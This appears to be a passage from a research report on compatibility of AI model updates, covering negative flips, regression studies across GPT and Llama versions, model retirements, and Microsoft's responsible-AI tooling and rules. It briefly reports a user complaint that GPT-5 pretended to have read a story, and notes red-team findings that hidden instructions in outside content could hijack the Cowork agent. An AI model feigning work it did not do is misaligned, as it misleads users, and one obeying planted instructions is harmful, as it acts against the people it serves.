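Developers could accept incompatible updates and retrain the users. Guideline 18, "Notify users about changes", fits this approach, while guideline 14 recommends caution about the change itself. But a developer who hasn't measured compatibility doesn't know what to warn users about, and a notice has no effect on a blacklist. Retraining also takes work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months to adapt its product the first time it replaced its language model. With a set of tests and a fixed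 procedure, this fell to a couple of weeks. Adapting is therefore feasible, but much faster when people can see what broke.

Another suggestion is to show the AI's confidence, so that users can be careful where the new model is unsure. This helps somewhat, because Srivastava's team found that the lost answers tended to have low confidence. But some had high confidence, and *ELODI* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, also describes confident mistakes among the new errors. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the new model's confidence was the best predictor of new errors on multiple-choice questions and simpler math. Comparing the old and new models' probabilities worked better on harder math and code.

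The strongest objection is that some old behavior ought to change. Correcting the old model's mistakes never lowers the compatibility score, so it already allows for most such changes. The score becomes misleading when the task has changed and the test labels are out of date. Srivastava and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably give up some compatibility for accuracy if the cases the update breaks are rare in practice and the stakes are low.

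### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training*, by Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020), introduced the term most later researchers use for this problem, "negative flip". A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way. In the example above, it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

They trained the same image classifier twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and compared ways of reducing flips:

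| Method | Negative flip rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Copying the old model's outputs only where it was right | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| Copying its outputs on all images | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Copying on all images, with extra weight where it was right | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Averaging 16 models, both before and after the update | 1.70% | 25.98% |

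Putting extra weight on images the old model got right, which is the dissonance loss with λ = 1, barely helped. On a dataset of plants and animals, it raised the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. It did better when the new model was larger than the old one, cutting flips from 4.89% to 3.78%, but copying the old model's outputs with extra weight on those images cut them to about 2.9%. Yan and colleagues explain that a weight large enough to matter tends to make the model memorize its training images. The old model's outputs carry more information, even on images it got wrong. In these tests, copying all of its outputs worked better than copying only the right answers, although Bansal's team had reason to worry about copying mistakes.

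The averaged models had the fewest flips, but running 16 models at once is too expensive for most products. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to security, where an updated model can be fooled by deliberately misleading inputs that the old model resisted.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied this problem in language models, citing Bansal's work on mental models. They trained several open models for particular tasks, then repeated the training on newer versions of those models. On a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy was 72.7% with Llama 1 and 72.9% with Llama 2, but 10.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong. To reduce these flips, they trained the new model further, pulling it toward the old model wherever it predicted the wrong next word and toward the ordinary updated model elsewhere.

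This cut the flips by about 40%. It also raised accuracy to 79.5%, and a model with fewer errors will have fewer new errors, so part of the improvement may come from accuracy rather than compatibility. For an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, where the new model was much better to begin with, flips on the same test rose slightly. The method requires training the new model, so someone who rents a closed model can't use it.

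### What counts as right for a language model

The compatibility score assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Neither assumption holds when a language model writes a summary or an email.

To account for the randomness, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably regressed if the share of right answers fell by a statistically significant amount of at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard math problems rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems regressed. On an instruction-following test, the average rose by 1.9 points and 8.3% of the items regressed. All nine comparisons contained both improvements and regressions. Xu and Wu chose tests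 on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so everyday work probably involves fewer regressions. Asking each question only once would be a poor check, because a single try showed a right answer turning wrong in just 87 of the 202 reliable regressions.

For open-ended text, Echterhoff and colleagues compared each output with a reference text and counted a regression whenever the new output matched it less well than the old one. By this measure, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 made 49% of dialogue summaries worse, although the average score went up slightly. Because even a tiny drop counts, two equally good models with small random differences would produce about 50%, so the size of the drop is more informative than the count. The team also measured how often one wrong answer replaced another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

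Whether an output is acceptable also depends on how it is used. Xu and Wu found that instruction following dropped by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when they ignored small differences in format. Someone reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. The wording of the prompt also affects the regression rate. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged how relevant documents were to a search. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini gave a regression rate of 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

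The most workable definition is therefore that an output is right if it passes the check that a particular user or program applies to it. Under this definition, a single compatibility score for a general-purpose model is nearly meaningless, because its developer can't know all those checks. Testing also becomes the job of the people who depend on the model again.

### Replacements in 2025 and 2026

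OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, the model many people were used to, from ChatGPT. A new component called a router chose which model answered each question. Users complained, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a week, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who admitted underestimating how much users valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o later left regular use in ChatGPT, 641 days after its release.

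Some of the complaints fit Bansal's account closely. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, a creative professional called the sudden loss of GPT-4o a huge blow to business. Others objected to GPT-5's personality or to losing the choice of model, which no compatibility score would measure. All these complaints come from people upset enough to post, so they can't show how many users did worse work with GPT-5.

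Companies that build on rented models have even less choice, because the provider eventually switches the old model off. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied 5,139 code changes in open-source projects that referred to models or services retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the actual migrations away from switched-off models came after the shutdown date. Kim's coders classed only 40% of these late migrations as repairs to a working product, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke. The share of late migrations was 86% to 97% for three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice, and about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, though moving off the OpenAI service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

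In about 8% of the real migrations, the failure was hard to see because the application hid the error behind an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

A provider can avoid the outage by sending requests to a different model, but then users may not notice the change. The AI Downside's blog post *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that from September 14 the Chinese company DeepSeek would answer requests for its V4 Pro model with the cheaper V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek said that Flash did better in every area the company tested. Customers would need to run their own tests to know whether Flash was better for their work, but in Kim's data fewer than 5% of the messages describing a change of model mentioned any tests.

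## How the research entered Microsoft's engineering practice

Microsoft turned some parts of its research on human-AI interaction into tools that product teams would want to use, and other parts into rules that they had to follow. Published advice alone would not have had much effect, because teams were free to ignore it.

### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Eric Horvitz and Brad Smith, now Microsoft's vice chair and president, founded Aether (short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research") in 2016 to recommend policies and practices for AI. Experts from across the company ran its working groups, which wrote guidance and built tools. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, Aether helped develop Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

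In Aether's first year, one working group proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI. A project needs a special review if there is a significant chance that its use or misuse will seriously injure someone, damage their legal position or life opportunities, or restrict their human rights. Aether ran these reviews itself at first. In "Flourishing in the age of AI", an episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, Horvitz recalled that reviewers had handled hundreds of cases, stopping some projects and modifying others.

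In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, leads it. The office worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI. Microsoft published the second version in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Aether went back to giving advice, mostly on new and difficult problems, while the office oversees compliance with the rules.

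### Planning a feature with the HAX Toolkit

When product teams began to use the 18 guidelines, they ran into practical problems, and the researchers built the HAX Toolkit (short for human-AI experience) in response. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* explains what each tool was for:

- **Workbook.** Following a guideline can affect which data a team collects and how it trains its model, so it is cheaper to plan early with every discipline in the room. More than 40 AI practitioners helped develop the workbook for these conversations.
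- **Design library.** There are many ways to follow a guideline, and teams struggled to choose. The researchers distilled hundreds of examples from everyday products into reusable design patterns.
- **Playbook.** Teams often discovered problems late, when they cost more to fix. The playbook takes a team through common failures of software that processes language. Twelve user experience practitioners gave feedback on it.

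Suppose a team is planning a feature that summarizes meetings and lists who promised to do what. The team's designers, engineers, data scientists and managers use the workbook to go through the guidelines and decide which matter most. They might put guideline 9 (efficient correction) near the top, because the summary could assign a task to the wrong person, and leave guideline 13 (learning from user behavior) for later.

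They then plan the time and resources for the guidelines they chose, which Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences* describes as the workbook's other purpose. If they want users to give feedback on single tasks (guideline 15), the engineers need somewhere to store it and should know this before they build the feature. Next, the designers look up guideline 9 in the design library and adapt one of its patterns. Finally, the team uses the playbook to think through possible failures, such as the feature missing a promise, inventing one or confusing two speakers, and decides how the user would notice and fix each mistake.

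The workbook offers a sensible way to plan, but it also lets a team decide that a guideline isn't worth the effort. Teams sometimes have to set a guideline aside because it conflicts with another. But a team with a deadline could also postpone guideline 2, which says to show users how well the system works. Products in the 2019 study often violated that guideline. Microsoft's toolkit website still lists all three tools, although that doesn't mean anyone is updating them.

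### Finding errors and comparing models

Other tools are for the people who build the model. Error Analysis, part of Microsoft's open-source Responsible AI Toolbox, breaks down a model's results to show where it fails. For instance, a model that reads 90% of 1,000 receipts correctly might be right on 94% of the 900 clear ones but only 54% of the 100 blurred ones. Microsoft's reference guide to the Standard, a list of the research that influenced it, traces the tool to a 2018 paper by Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Horvitz. Players in Bansal's assembly-line game had to discover the AI's error boundary by losing money, but Error Analysis lets developers look for a model's error boundary before release, when they can still fix the model or warn users.

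InterpretML, another open-source toolkit, helps show how each input feature affects a model's output. The Standard suggests it for people who need to understand a model's predictions. The 2021 study of explanations gives some reason to doubt that this information will improve their decisions, but developers can still use it to find faults in the model.

The research on updates led to BackwardCompatibilityML, an open-source library. It includes training penalties, like those Bansal and colleagues proposed, for errors that the old model didn't make. It also draws diagrams comparing two models. A team that rents a language model can't use the penalties, but it can compare the old and new models' errors on tasks with clear right answers.

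### What the Standard requires

The 2022 Standard divides the six principles into goals, and each goal into requirements. Microsoft (2022), in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, described the goals as outcomes that teams "must strive to secure". Seven of the goals also come with a list of recommended tools and practices, which are optional. Several requirements closely match the research:

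| Subject | Requirement | Related research |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (A5.2) | People overseeing the system must be able to understand "when and how to override, intervene, or interrupt the system" | Guidelines 8 and 9 |
| Over-reliance (A5.2, T1.2) | The design must help people "remain aware of the possible tendency of over-relying on outputs" | Studies of AI-advised decisions |
| Limits (T2.2) | Published documentation must cover "limitations, including uses for which the system was not designed or evaluated" | Guidelines 1 and 2 |
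| Reliability (RS1.4) | Teams must set acceptable operating conditions and "an acceptable error rate for the system when operating within these ranges" | Error boundaries |
| Failures (RS2.2) | If a team can't prevent a predictable failure by design, it must "build a fallback option" | Guideline 10 and the playbook |
| Changes (RS2.3) | The plan for unforeseen failures must describe "how customers, partners, and end users will be notified of changes" | Guideline 18 |

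Microsoft's reference guide credits the 2019 guidelines paper with showing that teams can put transparency and reliability into the interface as well as the documentation, and with making clear how important it is to plan for failures. This is more direct evidence of influence than a resemblance between the research and a rule, which doesn't prove that one produced the other. The guide doesn't list Bansal's papers on mental models, explanations or updates, but it isn't meant to be exhaustive, so they may still have had some influence.

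The most useful requirements may be those that make teams test their products with people. A team must check, in realistic conditions and with a version close to release, whether the people responsible for overseeing a system can do so. If the system informs decisions about people, the team must also check whether the decision-makers and the people affected can interpret its output reasonably well. The reference guide credits two studies of interpretability for this second requirement, one with data scientists and one with non-experts. Both showed that Microsoft's intuitions about what people would understand could be wrong, as the failed experiment on guideline 2 also suggests.

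But a product can pass these tests and still make decisions worse, because the requirements don't include checking whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A doctor might understand a program's output and still accept its bad advice.

No requirement covers the compatibility of updates either. The closest are the rules on unforeseen failures, which require a team to have a plan for rolling the system back, know how long a rollback would take, and tell users about changes. The team must also revise its documentation when functionality changes or new information about accuracy appears. These rules help after an update has caused trouble, but they don't require a team to count the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

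When the hospital program's accuracy rose from 95% to 98%, its errors moved to elderly patients. If the team had set an acceptable error rate of 5%, the update would have passed easily. The Standard's fairness rules might catch this problem, because they require teams to compare performance across demographic groups that may be at risk of worse service, and age could define one. However, the rules compare groups within one version, not the new version with the old, so they probably wouldn't help if the errors had moved to patients with an unusual combination of test results.

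### How far the rules bind

The Standard recommends that teams follow the 18 guidelines under three of its goals: human oversight, intelligibility (how well people can understand why a system produced an output) and managing failures. It never requires teams to follow the guidelines. It recommends Error Analysis only under the fairness goals, and only "if appropriate for the system". It doesn't mention the HAX workbook or BackwardCompatibilityML.

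Even the requirements give teams a lot of discretion. For human oversight, a team chooses its own tests and sets its own criteria for release. If the product misses them, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until it is closed, but the rule doesn't require the team to delay the release. This flexibility is understandable in a company whose products range from spam filters to medical software, but a team could comply fully and still release a product that people struggle to oversee.

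Researchers outside Microsoft have also studied why responsible AI work stalls inside companies. In a 2021 paper cited in the reference guide, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues describe the practical obstacles and stress that companies need organizational structures to support the work. Microsoft relies largely on such structures. According to its compliance documentation, no team is solely responsible for getting others to adopt responsible AI practices, and the company combines bottom-up work with oversight from its leaders.

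Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 sensitive uses, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of projects that reviewers stopped or changed, which would be a better measure of their power than the review totals. It does contain one example of a firm limit. The teams responsible for Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, halt a deployment if the agent's answers fall short in automated tests of whether they are safe and match their sources.

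### Advice on reliance

Aether's guidance on reliance goes further than the Standard's instruction to keep people aware of the problem. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who helped write the guidelines, leads Microsoft's *Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative* from Aether. The initiative aims to help people avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance, where they reject or don't use an AI that performs well. A warning on every answer might reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The initiative set out to produce research, advice for practitioners and interface patterns, and it refers designers to the HAX design library for examples.

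Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), draw on aviation for similar advice. Pilots sometimes trusted the autopilot too much, lost track of what it was doing, and were then unprepared to take over. Sellen and Horvitz recommend that products show new users examples of both correct and incorrect output, display well-calibrated confidence, and monitor usage data for signs that people are accepting too much of the output. They also refer designers to the 2019 guidelines.

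The advice about examples fits the finding by Bansal's team that players did better once they knew what the AI's mistakes looked like. An update can make the examples out of date, so a team would need to check them with each new model. Displaying confidence has less support as a way to improve decisions, since Vaccaro's 2024 analysis found no significant benefit. It may still be worth doing if it helps people decide which answers to check.

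Sellen and Horvitz also question whether people should be monitoring machines at all. They cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. For some tasks, they suggest having the machine monitor the person instead, as a spell checker does when it checks what the user writes.

### The new Standard and Copilot's agents

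By 2026 Microsoft had rewritten the Standard with the help of more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. Some requirements now apply to all models, platforms or applications, and others only to particular cases, such as agents. A new chapter covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft deploys. It calls for three things that predate the move from classifiers to language models: designs that help users interpret outputs correctly, safeguards against inappropriate reliance, and ways for operators to override or halt the system.

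The main text of the 2026 report doesn't mention Aether, the HAX Toolkit or the 18 guidelines. Its account of who governs AI at Microsoft includes the board, a council led by Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and "champions" in the product groups. Horvitz's undated page still describes Aether as an active adviser to senior leaders, the Office of Responsible AI and engineering teams. A description of formal authority may not need to include an adviser, but the omission makes it hard to tell how much influence Aether has now.

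Some of the new products do have features that resemble those in the research. Copilot Cowork, which became generally available in June 2026, is an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings. It asks for approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites, shows users what it is doing and lets them interrupt or take over. Horvitz's 1999 program could also ask before acting, and guideline 8 recommends making an AI easy to dismiss.

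Approval helps only if users read what they are approving. Someone who has approved 50 harmless emails may not look closely at the next one. Sellen and Horvitz described this problem with attention. Microsoft doesn't report how often Cowork's users catch a mistaken action.

### Which products changed because of the research?

Microsoft's publication of the tools is well documented, and the Standard shows which ideas became rules. There is much less evidence that the research changed a particular product.

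Cowork is probably the best example. Because it can act for the user, it had to go through a sensitive-use review, a process Aether created. Reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team then added several safeguards, including the approval step. The review process connects Aether's work to a named product, but the guidelines and the studies of human-AI teams aren't credited in the report.

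Aether also organized studies of GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot before their release. It gave the product teams guidance months before the models became generally available, but Horvitz's page doesn't describe what the teams changed as a result. In the podcast, he didn't name the projects that reviewers had stopped or modified. Microsoft's history of the HAX Toolkit reports tests with real product teams without naming them. None of these accounts identifies a product that changed because of the 18 guidelines, the experiments on explanations or the research on compatible updates.

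### Testing updates to agents

Two newer tools could help with updates, though Microsoft doesn't present them as products of the compatibility research. ASSERT, released in June 2026, turns written requirements for a model or agent into test cases and scores the results. RAMPART, released in May 2026, lets developers turn past attacks and incidents into tests they can rerun whenever they change the software. Both suit language models better than BackwardCompatibilityML does, because a team can define what counts as an acceptable output.

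Teams would still have to compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose an agent passes 180 of 200 tests before an update and 186 afterwards. The update might have fixed 15 failures and broken 9 cases that used to work, but the totals would show only an improvement of 6. ASSERT records which version of the tests a team ran, so this comparison should be feasible. The 2026 report doesn't mention any rule that requires teams to make it.
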